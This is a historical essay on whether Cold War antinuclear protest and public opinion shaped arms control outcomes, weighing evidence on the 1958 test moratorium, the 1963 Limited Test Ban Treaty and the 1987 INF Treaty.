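# Did Cold War Antinuclear Publics Change Arms Control Outcomes?

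## The dispute, the rival explanations and what would count as evidence

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and very large numbers of people periodically campaigned to stop them. The two governments also practised arms control, meaning agreements or mutual restraint that limit the testing, number, type or use of weapons, as distinct from disarmament, which reduces or abolishes them. Historians disagree about how much the campaigns influenced arms control outcomes. "Antinuclear public" covers both the organised protesters and the far larger population that feared nuclear war or fallout but never joined a march. The two groups did not always want the same things.

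President George Bush gave one answer in a televised debate during his 1992 re-election campaign: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" (Commission on Presidential Debates, *October 11, 1992 First Half Debate Transcript*, 1992). He said that "peace through strength" had worked and that the Cold War was over. The freeze was a proposal for both superpowers to verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and it had drawn huge support ten years earlier.

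Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, answered Bush in the Boston Review. He argued that American officials "did listen to critics of the nuclear arms race" and changed policy as a result. *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave on his book of that name, reports his bolder general thesis that public opinion, driven by the movement, was "the critical factor" in governments' decisions to reduce, limit, forswear and abandon nuclear weapons over sixty years.

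Taken literally, Bush's claim was wrong. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that from the spring of 1982 he chaired a White House group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. But a government can listen to its critics in order to defeat them, so this is weak evidence for Wittner's argument. Bush also treated the end of the Cold War and the arms agreements that preceded it as one outcome, though a military buildup could have contributed to one and not the other.

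### The arms race and its two waves of protest

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that world stockpiles peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. Nearly all of them were American or Soviet. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that about 12,000 remain, in at least nine countries.

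Antinuclear protest came in waves. An early one followed Hiroshima and faded within a few years, as people came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb. The first large wave, which mainly demanded an end to testing, began in about 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It lasted until 1963, when the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

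The second wave ran from about 1979 to 1987. Détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, had collapsed. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Western Europe from 1983 while offering talks to limit them, a policy known as the dual-track decision. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with plans for a nuclear buildup, and some of his officials talked loosely about winning a nuclear war. Americans campaigned for the freeze, while Europeans marched against the new missiles. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* puts the crowd in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 at 750,000. The wave had largely ebbed by 1987, when the superpowers signed the INF Treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

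There was little street protest between the waves, apart from local fights over missile defence. Yet Meyer notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after 1963 because the superpowers moved them underground. He attributes the waves of protest partly to experts who turn to the public for help when they are losing an argument inside government. Protest declines once governments appear to have the problem under control, whether or not they do.

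Most protesters had no direct power over the negotiators. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the test ban, and the superpowers alone negotiated the missile agreements of 1972 and 1987. Dutch marchers could not vote in American elections, and Soviet citizens could not vote out their own government. Protesters therefore had to apply pressure indirectly, through the American Congress, which paid for the weapons, or through the NATO allies that had to host them. Kenneth Adelman, who directed Reagan's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered the West European governments as "nervous about their public, scared to death". Wittner adds another route, through the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whom he believes the movement had influenced.

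### Four explanations

According to Wittner, public pressure works because a government that ignores the antinuclear public risks losing votes, funding for its weapons, or the loyalty of its allies. He quotes George Shultz, the Secretary of State, warning Reagan after the 1984 election that Congress "will not support key weapons systems without meaningful negotiations". Wittner's explanation needs this kind of evidence, which shows officials privately weighing a specific political risk, though the source here is Shultz's own memoir. David Patterson, a historian who commented on Wittner's talk at the Wilson Center, broadly agreed but thought the movement was only one of several important influences on leaders who were mostly pragmatic.

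The realist account starts instead from state interests, the military balance and relative power. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) interprets the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 as tools the superpowers used to protect their joint dominance. Both feared that West Germany would get its own bomb and that nuclear weapons would spread to newly independent states, and both faced allies and citizens who were tiring of the Cold War's costs. On this reading, the test ban mattered because a country that cannot test in the atmosphere will find it much harder to build a bomb. Cameron does give public discontent a role, but as a threat to order that the superpowers wanted to contain rather than satisfy.

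"Peace through strength" is the usual version of this account for the 1980s. Its narrow form concerns the INF Treaty. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Shultz saw that the path to a treaty "had to begin with an arms buildup", because Moscow was not prepared to cut its SS-20 missiles otherwise. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, point out that the American Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in under fifteen minutes, and quote Gorbachev's later remark that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". The broad form holds that Reagan set out to win the Cold War and did. Edwards (2020) argues for it in *How Ronald Reagan Won the Cold War*. Boot (2024) rejects it in *Ronald Reagan didn't win the cold war* and complains that it still misleads American policy towards China.

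The narrow claim is much better supported than the broad one. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the historian Melvyn Leffler quotes Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's closest aide, as saying that American rhetoric and armaments had perhaps "played no role whatsoever" in Soviet decisions. Leffler adds that many other Soviet officials credited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

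The argument from economic strain is mostly about the Soviet Union. Weapons are expensive, and a state with a stagnant economy will want to spend less on them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, blamed his country's troubles on economic isolation, low investment and a lack of innovation. Yet he also wrote that the answer to SDI had required only "an acceptable small rise in defense spending". If he was right, the strain was chronic and largely domestic in origin. It would explain why a Soviet reformer should welcome arms cuts, but not why they came in 1987 rather than 1980. The encyclopedia article *Cold War Termination* similarly says that structural forces in general did not determine when or how the Cold War would end.

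Leffler favours the leaders' own convictions as the explanation. He thinks that Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons and avoid Armageddon mattered more than his buildup, and that Gorbachev mattered more than Reagan. His best evidence is that Reagan held to this wish even though many of his advisers disdained it. Adelman thought that the two leaders "were in fairyland" when they discussed abolition at Reykjavik in 1986. A politician who is only following the polls does not usually go further than his own officials will accept. But by Leffler's own account, Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders from his first days in office, and a conviction that a president held all along cannot by itself explain why policy changed in a particular year.

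The four accounts give a historian different things to look for.

| Explanation | When policy should move | What private papers should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Soon after protest or alarm peaks, and most where a government faces an election or a vote on money | Officials who worry about voters, Congress or allied parliaments, and change a position because of it |
| Strategic interest | After a crisis, a new weapon or a shift in the balance, whatever the crowds are doing | Discussion of rivals, allies and targets, with opinion as something to manage |
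| Economic strain | When budgets tighten, with the poorer side giving up more | Costings, and arguments about better uses for the money |
| Leaders' convictions | When a leader arrives or has a change of mind, often against advice | The same views in diaries and private talk as in speeches |

More than one row can apply to the same decision. The MX, the large new land-based missile at the centre of Reagan's programme, is an example. The administration wanted two hundred and Congress paid for fifty. Zakheim, who admires Reagan's strategy, grants in *Winning the Cold War* that support from the freeze movement emboldened Congress against the missile. Shultz later said that the trouble with deploying land-based missiles "always argued very strongly for a hard push" on talks about long-range weapons. So the public helped to change the military balance, which then changed what was in America's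 strategic interest. A historian who read only the papers from the last step would see a decision that fits the realist explanation and would miss the public's part in it.

Public pressure can also work by shaping leaders' convictions. The History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* quotes Gorbachev as saying that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. Some scholars hold a joint-effect model, in which protest changes policy only when it also has political allies, favourable public opinion or both.

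### Why the evidence is hard to read

Wittner sees a correlation between the movement's peaks and more vigorous government action on arms control. The correlation is real enough, but the events that lead people to protest also frighten governments, so it would appear even if officials had paid no attention to the protests. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, gave Kennedy and Khrushchev their own reasons to want a treaty.

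Government policy also affects protest movements. Meyer explains that a conciliatory government makes a movement less urgent, so crowds may be shrinking just when they have had their effect. Some effects appear years later, and others leave little evidence because they consist of a weapon not being built.

Dates alone rarely settle the dispute. On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* reports that the political scientist Beth Fischer regards it as the turning point of his policy. The date rules out Gorbachev's influence, since he did not come to power until March 1985, but it leaves most other explanations open. The speech followed huge European demonstrations and the arrival of the first new NATO missiles. It also came at the start of an election year, and Reagan had drafted its emotional ending by hand.

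Political leaders seldom credit protest for their decisions, especially on national security, so Meyer puts little trust in memoirs and interviews with officials. *Cold War Termination* notes that in early accounts, Reagan, Shultz and other senior figures credited themselves with ending the Cold War. This is a problem for Wittner, who relies heavily on what such people told him or wrote, but it does not refute his case. An official who admits that protest influenced him is speaking against his own interest, so his admission deserves more weight than self-praise.

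Activists, by contrast, are tempted to claim too much credit. The disarmament movement claimed credit for the INF Treaty, and the title of the article in *The Nation* also credits activists. But Meyer sees a bias towards pessimism as well, because a coalition that has demanded abolition will find it hard to celebrate a limit on testing.

Governments also make some concessions for show. In November 1981 Reagan announced the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range ones. Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, said the aim was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed". Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, described the proposal at the Wilson Center as a ploy to win the public over to the deployments. Other officials denied that it was designed to fail, but they also connected it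 with antinuclear opinion. If Graham and Riveles are right, the public achieved agenda-setting (getting a government to take up a proposal), but through people who did not want the proposal to succeed.

Meyer's remedy is to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest. This is sensible, but it depends on how well we know the alternative explanations. A leader's private convictions are the hardest of these to observe, and a determined sceptic can nearly always use them to explain the change instead.

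### Five outcomes, and how to test a claim about one decision

Wittner and his critics often have different results in mind when they argue about influence. Five are worth keeping apart:

- A change in rhetoric. In April 1982 Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
- The opening of talks, which a government can do without any intention of reaching agreement.
- The terms of a treaty. The test ban of 1963 left underground testing legal.
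- Ratification. President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, in 1979, and the Senate never voted on it.
- Actual forces or their use: fifty MX missiles in place of two hundred, or a bomb that nobody dropped.

These need not move together. Reagan's language softened in 1982, and the new missiles still reached Europe the following year.

Crediting protest with any of the five is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without the protest. Nobody can test such a claim directly, so a useful counterfactual changes as little as possible. We can keep Reagan, the SS-20s and the Soviet economy, remove the antinuclear public, and ask which particular decision would have come out differently or later.

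Historians can look for evidence by process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through documents and testimony. Finding that ministers had settled a matter before the protests began, for example, would rule out the claim that the protests caused the decision. A private record of a leader explaining that he is giving way to public opinion would strongly support that claim, because such a record would be surprising if opinion had not mattered.

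In late February 1987, Gorbachev stopped demanding that the Americans accept limits on SDI as a condition of any agreement on intermediate-range missiles. According to Chernyaev's notes from the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the move would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Wittner, who cites the notes in the Boston Review, also says that antinuclear activists had advised the step.

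This evidence is strong, though not conclusive, because it is private, dates from the time, and comes from the man who made the decision. But a leader who needs his colleagues' consent chooses arguments that will persuade them, and Gorbachev's later remark about the pistol points to a security motive for the same act. Without an antinuclear public he would probably still have wanted the Pershings gone, but it is harder to see why he would have dropped his condition on SDI that month with nothing in return. The notes therefore support public influence on the timing of the offer and its separation from SDI more than on the treaty's central term. That term, however, was the old zero option, which Reagan himself traced to "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

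## The test moratorium of 1958 and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

American officials repeatedly recorded their worries about public opinion during the debate over nuclear testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects sixty-five declassified documents on the subject, and "world opinion" appears in them under both Eisenhower and Kennedy. So do China, West Germany and the American lead in weapons design. The case for public influence is much stronger for the 1958 moratorium than for the 1963 treaty.

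### The fallout scare

On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, though the testers had expected 8. A military analysis that May concluded that fallout from such an explosion could endanger life across about 5,000 square miles. Fallout from Bravo landed on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat. Its crew fell ill, and radiation played a part in one crew member's death.

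The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health, though its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that the body treats much like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's growing bones and teeth. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) describes radioactive rain over Chicago in 1955, strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959, and a "full-blown fallout scare" across the country. In St. Louis, a citizens' committee collected thousands of baby teeth and reported in 1961 that their strontium-90 levels had risen. The scare had a real basis. A 2001 government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

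Scientists gave the campaign its authority. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling took a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, to the United Nations. The main American organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, whose co-chairman was the magazine editor Norman Cousins. Cousins wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which appeared in November 1957 and called on all countries to stop testing immediately. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, he presented a test halt both as a cure for contamination and as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". The public wanted a ban for both reasons, but after 1963 concern about contamination and support for arms control would no longer go together.

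SANE preferred famous signatures to marches, but Women Strike for Peace, which began in Washington in 1961, soon brought out fifty thousand women to protest in sixty cities. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* recounts that the group also lobbied Congress constantly and sent fifty women to the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962.

By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium then in force. But Boyer adds that opposition to testing fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The organised protesters, unlike the wider public, were steady in their demand.

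### How testing reached the top of Eisenhower's agenda

Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, suggested a moratorium on large tests to Eisenhower on 5 February 1954, more than three weeks before Bravo, so protesters did not have to invent the idea of a test halt. The government's *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) shows that the idea quickly gained more powerful backers after the Bravo accident. In early April, Prime Minister Nehru of India proposed a "standstill agreement", and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked Eisenhower to explore an end to hydrogen bomb tests.

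When the National Security Council discussed a moratorium in May, the Defense Department opposed it. Eisenhower liked its propaganda possibilities. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he complained, and he thought accepting a moratorium might put the Russians "on the spot". But he was reluctant to overrule the AEC, and the matter stalled.

Eisenhower preferred to discuss Atoms for Peace, his 1953 scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, rather than a test ban. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds that he was not instinctively drawn to a test halt, and that protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that arms talks had to put testing first. Knopf's claim is about agenda-setting, and the private record supports it. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, which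 argues that the movement was influential, reports that Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban in September 1956 because of "the rising concern of people everywhere" about radiation.

In June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, physicists from the weapons laboratories, told Eisenhower that further tests would produce bombs with hardly any fallout. He answered that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Yet he was soon predicting "an absolutely clean bomb" to reporters, while Dulles wrote urging him not to reverse himself on a test ban, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. Early tests of "clean" bombs produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima weapon. Eisenhower publicly endorsed a test ban that year, but made it conditional on inspections and a halt in the production of bomb material. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited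 Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, think these conditions guaranteed a Soviet refusal.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Four weeks later Dulles told a group of senior advisers that America risked losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. He asked whether further refining weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, objected strongly.

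Dulles's remarks are unusually strong evidence because he was unsympathetic to the peace movement, was speaking in private, and was using public opinion to argue for a specific change of policy against a colleague who opposed it. But the opinion he feared was mostly foreign. American voters mattered less to his argument than the Japanese government, which had to defend its alliance with the United States after the *Lucky Dragon* incident.

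By 1958, more than public opinion had changed. Four days before the Soviet announcement, a working group under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should lead the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons of nearly all weight classes. A test ban would tend to preserve that lead. The group also thought that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban, except for small underground explosions. Eisenhower also had his own conviction, telling Strauss that August that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

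Public opinion probably forced Eisenhower to give the Soviets some answer, and Bethe's findings made it seem that the United States would lose little from a moratorium. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. All three powers hurried through a last round of tests and then stopped.

### Inspectors and earthquakes

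Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air from far away because it scatters radioactive debris and sends out pressure waves. An underground explosion mainly shakes the earth, so it can be hard to tell apart from an earthquake. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites of ambiguous tremors, and the experts did not settle who would decide when to send them.

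Within months the Americans had gone back on the experts' figures, because new data from underground tests in Nevada suggested that telling explosions from earthquakes would be much harder than the experts had thought. The Air Force office that analysed the data had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Albert Latter of RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force, then showed that a bomb in a huge cavern would make a far weaker tremor. Hiding a ten-kiloton test would take a cavern of about a million cubic metres, which few people thought practical, but the theory was sound. In July 1959, after a briefing on these uncertainties, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

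The Soviets suspected that inspection was a cover for spying. They had some reason to, since Eisenhower himself saw it as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". From 1960 the quarrel was largely about how many visits a year foreign inspectors could make to suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford give these figures:

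| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, by the end of the year |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would have settled for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | None |

A summit could probably have closed a gap of two or three inspections, and the two sides had hoped to settle the issue at one in Paris in May 1960. That summit collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before it. In 1963 the gap may have mattered less than it seemed to, because the two sides also disagreed about other details of the inspections, and a treaty allowing only five a year would have faced opposition from senators who wanted an ironclad system.

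American officials saw early that a ban excluding underground tests would need no inspectors. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in January 1959. Dulles refused to put it forward, saying that "public relations" required Washington to stick to a complete ban even if the chance of Soviet acceptance was one in a hundred, because otherwise America would be blamed when the talks failed. Concern for public opinion therefore delayed, by at least a few months, the kind of treaty the public eventually got. Eisenhower did offer a partial ban that April, but Khrushchev turned it down. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961 and again in August 1962, with the same result.

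The partial ban had therefore been proposed four years before it was signed. Any explanation of the 1963 treaty has to account for a Soviet change of mind, which makes it harder to give American marchers the main credit.

### Testing resumes

World opinion helped hold the United States to the moratorium. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the country "free" to resume testing but did not do so. In March 1960 the Defense Department and the AEC opposed any further commitment. Christian Herter, Dulles's successor as secretary of state, and his colleagues reminded them that "the international state of mind is one of opposition to nuclear tests", and Eisenhower accepted another year's halt to underground tests.

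Kennedy inherited the same pressures, and in his case we can see that opinion abroad restrained him more than opinion at home. According to the JFK Library, a Gallup poll of July 1961 found Americans in favour of testing by two to one. Kennedy agreed that the country should resume testing fairly soon, but he held back because, as he told his National Security Council in early August, "the UN problem is a serious one". He was worried about governments such as India's.

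Khrushchev resumed testing before the United States did, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union conducted 31 tests in three months, including a 50-megaton explosion that the UN General Assembly had asked it not to carry out. World opinion had little influence on Moscow that autumn. Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin within two weeks. "What choice did we have?" he said later. "They had spit in our eye three times."

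Kennedy waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere, and History News Network attributes the delay to revived protest. The documents only partly support this. The AEC's new chairman, Glenn Seaborg, advised testing while the Soviets were still testing because "reaction and pressure" might be much more severe later, and Kennedy waited anyway. He also worried that one of the planned Nevada tests would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph. But he used some of the time for a last attempt, with Macmillan, to get Soviet agreement on verification, and in the end he tested. Kimball and Boese count a record 178 tests by the nuclear powers in 1962. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure. Public opinion had made American leaders hesitate to resume testing first, but it lost most of its force once the Soviets had resumed.

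### From Cuba to Moscow

Seaborg thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known", a remark quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). Kennedy's interest predated the crisis. He had supported a test ban since 1956, and Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, stress that he pursued one persistently from his first days in office.

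Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and in November 1962 Kennedy asked Cousins to tell Khrushchev that the president wanted a test ban. Wittner describes what followed as citizen diplomacy. Cousins talked with Khrushchev for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban and accepted some inspections. When the talks stalled over the number of inspections, Cousins went back in April 1963 and calmed an angry Khrushchev. He then urged Kennedy to take "a breathtaking new approach" to the Russian people and drafted material for the speech Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. In it, Kennedy called for peace, announced new talks in Moscow and stopped American atmospheric testing for as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

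Wittner's account of the speech has good support from Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, who wrote that the State Department, left to itself, would never have proposed it. Influences other than Cousins could also explain the other steps. Khrushchev said he accepted inspections because an American negotiator had hinted at two to four of them, which the negotiator denied. The Moscow talks came out of secret letters that Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were already exchanging.

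It is also unclear how far Cousins's role shows the influence of a mass public, since he was a well-connected editor carrying messages between heads of government. Wittner replies that Cousins's position as a leader of the disarmament movement magnified his influence. That is fair, though Cousins got in to see Khrushchev because he was on an errand for the pope.

On 2 July Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on all but underground tests. Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain began talks in Moscow on 15 July. They raised the possibility of a complete ban, but Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection, and the negotiators finished the text of the partial treaty in ten days.

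### The strategic case

The best argument against the movement's importance is that each government had good strategic reasons to want this treaty. Kennedy feared that there would be "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear powers by the 1970s, and a nuclear China worried him most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing, and they considered joint military action with Moscow if China continued its nuclear program. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and this fear extended to the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would include West Germans. Washington intended the fleet to satisfy West Germany's nuclear ambitions without giving it a bomb of its own, but Moscow saw it as a step towards one.

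Another consideration was the American technical lead. In July 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, advised Kennedy that even a complete ban would probably favour the United States, and that an atmospheric ban would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He later told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would leave America with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain".

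Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) is the most ambitious version of the strategic account. He argues that the Cold War in Europe was fundamentally a dispute about German power, especially about whether West Germany would control nuclear weapons. By 1963, he argues, the powers had reached a largely unwritten settlement. West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and the Soviet Union would tolerate the Western presence in Berlin. The test ban was part of this settlement because West Germany, by signing it, committed itself more firmly to non-nuclear status.

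Much of the evidence fits Trachtenberg's view that the treaty involved a tacit bargain. Harriman's instructions envisaged that Washington would restrain its allies' nuclear ambitions while Moscow restrained China. Khrushchev wanted to discuss a German peace treaty and a pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact alongside the test ban, and Adenauer was bitter that nobody had consulted him. Other evidence fits less well. Harriman and Hailsham put off the wider European questions, and Adenauer's stated complaint was that East Germany's signature might imply recognition of its regime. Kennedy also assured the Senate that "this treaty is the whole agreement", in a message that Time printed. His assurance does not refute Trachtenberg, since a tacit bargain would have no written terms to disclose.

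The officials concerned doubted that the treaty would achieve their main aim, which weakens the strategic case. In October 1962 a senior CIA official predicted that China would carry on regardless. McNamara thought in early 1963 that China was unlikely to sign. Some of Kennedy's advisers pointed out that a country could develop a bomb through underground tests, and thought the ban merely "worth a try".

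A settlement over Germany also does not explain why the agreement was about testing. The powers could have started with a treaty against spreading nuclear weapons, which would have dealt with Germany more directly. They started with testing because they already had five years of drafts and arguments about it, largely as a result of the fallout scare.

The case of China shows how the two explanations can depend on each other. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to expose the Chinese as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". Refusing to sign a test ban was embarrassing because so many people had come to hate nuclear tests. Khrushchev thought that the partial ban met the demands of world opinion. He also opposed a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, arguing that people around the world would not understand it. This evidence is slight, and a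 Soviet leader had every reason to flatter the world's peoples. Still, the treaty would have done little to embarrass Beijing if nobody had minded about fallout.

Two American insiders gave the movement more credit than this. Seaborg attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling deserved the main credit for moving the president. Seaborg's admission carries weight because he had run the agency that did the testing. But both men were explaining American policy. An essay in The New York Review of Books expressed doubt that public opinion would have been enough without some "extraordinary circumstances", and that doubt seems right for the Soviet decision of July 1963.

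### Did Kennedy lead opinion or follow it?

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Kennedy told aides that getting it through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the ratification campaign. To build support, he set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely ran. In the account by Waging Nonviolence (2013), organisers educated the population during August and shifted public opinion.

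Most Americans already supported a test ban, at least conditionally, before the Moscow talks began. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris 1963), published on 8 July, a week before the talks, reported that 47 per cent favoured a ban without qualification, 26 per cent favoured one on conditions such as inspection, and 17 per cent were opposed. Only 10 per cent gave reducing fallout as their reason, while more cited finding a way to end tests or avoiding nuclear war. The same survey found 82 per cent in favour of American testing when the Soviets tested, so support for a ban was broad but depended heavily on Soviet behaviour. By September, after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, Harris found that support had risen modestly to about 80 per cent.

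Supporters of the treaty later recalled that letters to Congress in early August ran about fifteen to one against it. This is compatible with majority support, because an angry minority writes far more letters than a mildly pleased majority. The Citizens Committee's most useful work may have been to show senators that most of the public already supported the treaty.

It is hard to find Senate votes that the public campaign changed. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported that on 29 July, four days after the negotiators finished, officials were already predicting at least 80 votes for the treaty and about 20 against. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 to 19. The officials may have exaggerated the treaty's support, and their forecast presumably assumed that the White House would campaign. Even so, the forecast fits poorly with the idea that ratification needed a miracle.

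The larger danger to the treaty was opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, which could have defeated it. They approved the treaty in August in return for four safeguards: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that in September Kennedy also agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development. One supporter told the Senate that this was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty" and read out a Soviet statement to the Chinese, preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, that the Soviet Union too remained free to test underground and enlarge its stockpiles.

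On the evidence, most Americans wanted a test ban before Kennedy had one to offer, and his main influence on public opinion was to persuade people that this treaty was safe. Public approval made senators comfortable voting for the treaty, but it gave the treaty's supporters very little say over what the military demanded in return for its support.

### What the treaty changed

The American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing in the atmosphere for good. France continued until 1974 and China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, until 1980, but fallout dropped sharply. The campaign got most of what it wanted on fallout, the issue that had frightened parents.

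The treaty did almost nothing to slow the arms race. The Arms Control Association counts 815 underground tests by the United States and 496 by the Soviet Union. Most of the American tests and nearly all of the Soviet ones took place after the treaty. Boyer points out that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the earlier total is lower partly because that period included most of the moratorium. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". The historian Richard Rhodes makes a better case for the treaty as a check on proliferation, since underground tests cost much more than atmospheric ones.

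The movement then collapsed quickly. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem; by 1965, only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

Boyer considers the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's theory of "psychic numbing", in which people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face. He finds it suggestive but incomplete, because it cannot explain why the same public was alarmed in 1962 and calm in 1965. He offers reasons more specific to the period. Treaties gave an appearance of progress, and the thaw after Cuba did make war less likely. Underground tests put no strontium in the milk and no mushroom clouds on television. Publicity for nuclear power made the atom seem benign, and deterrence theory, in which the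 weapons existed to prevent their own use, made the arsenals sound almost reassuring. Vietnam also took over the activists' time. In July 1966, SANE's board reached disarmament and nuclear tests at item nine of its agenda and agreed that the war had to come first.

The dates suggest that Vietnam, the usual explanation, completed a decline that had already begun. The big American escalation came in February 1965, nearly a year after the Student Peace Union closed. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had noticed the change of mood by January 1964 and attributed it to the easing of tensions over Cuba, the treaty and signs of better relations with Moscow. Kimball and Boese likewise think that removing the most visible part of the arms race weakened the pressure for a complete test ban. Governments did not conclude one until 1996, and the American Senate rejected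 it three years later.

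## Public revulsion and the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945

Governments went on testing nuclear weapons for decades after 1963, but nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. If public revulsion helped prevent another use, that effect matters more than any treaty, but it is harder to prove. A decision not to use the bomb may leave only a few lines in the minutes of a meeting on another subject, rather than the drafts and signatures that a treaty leaves.

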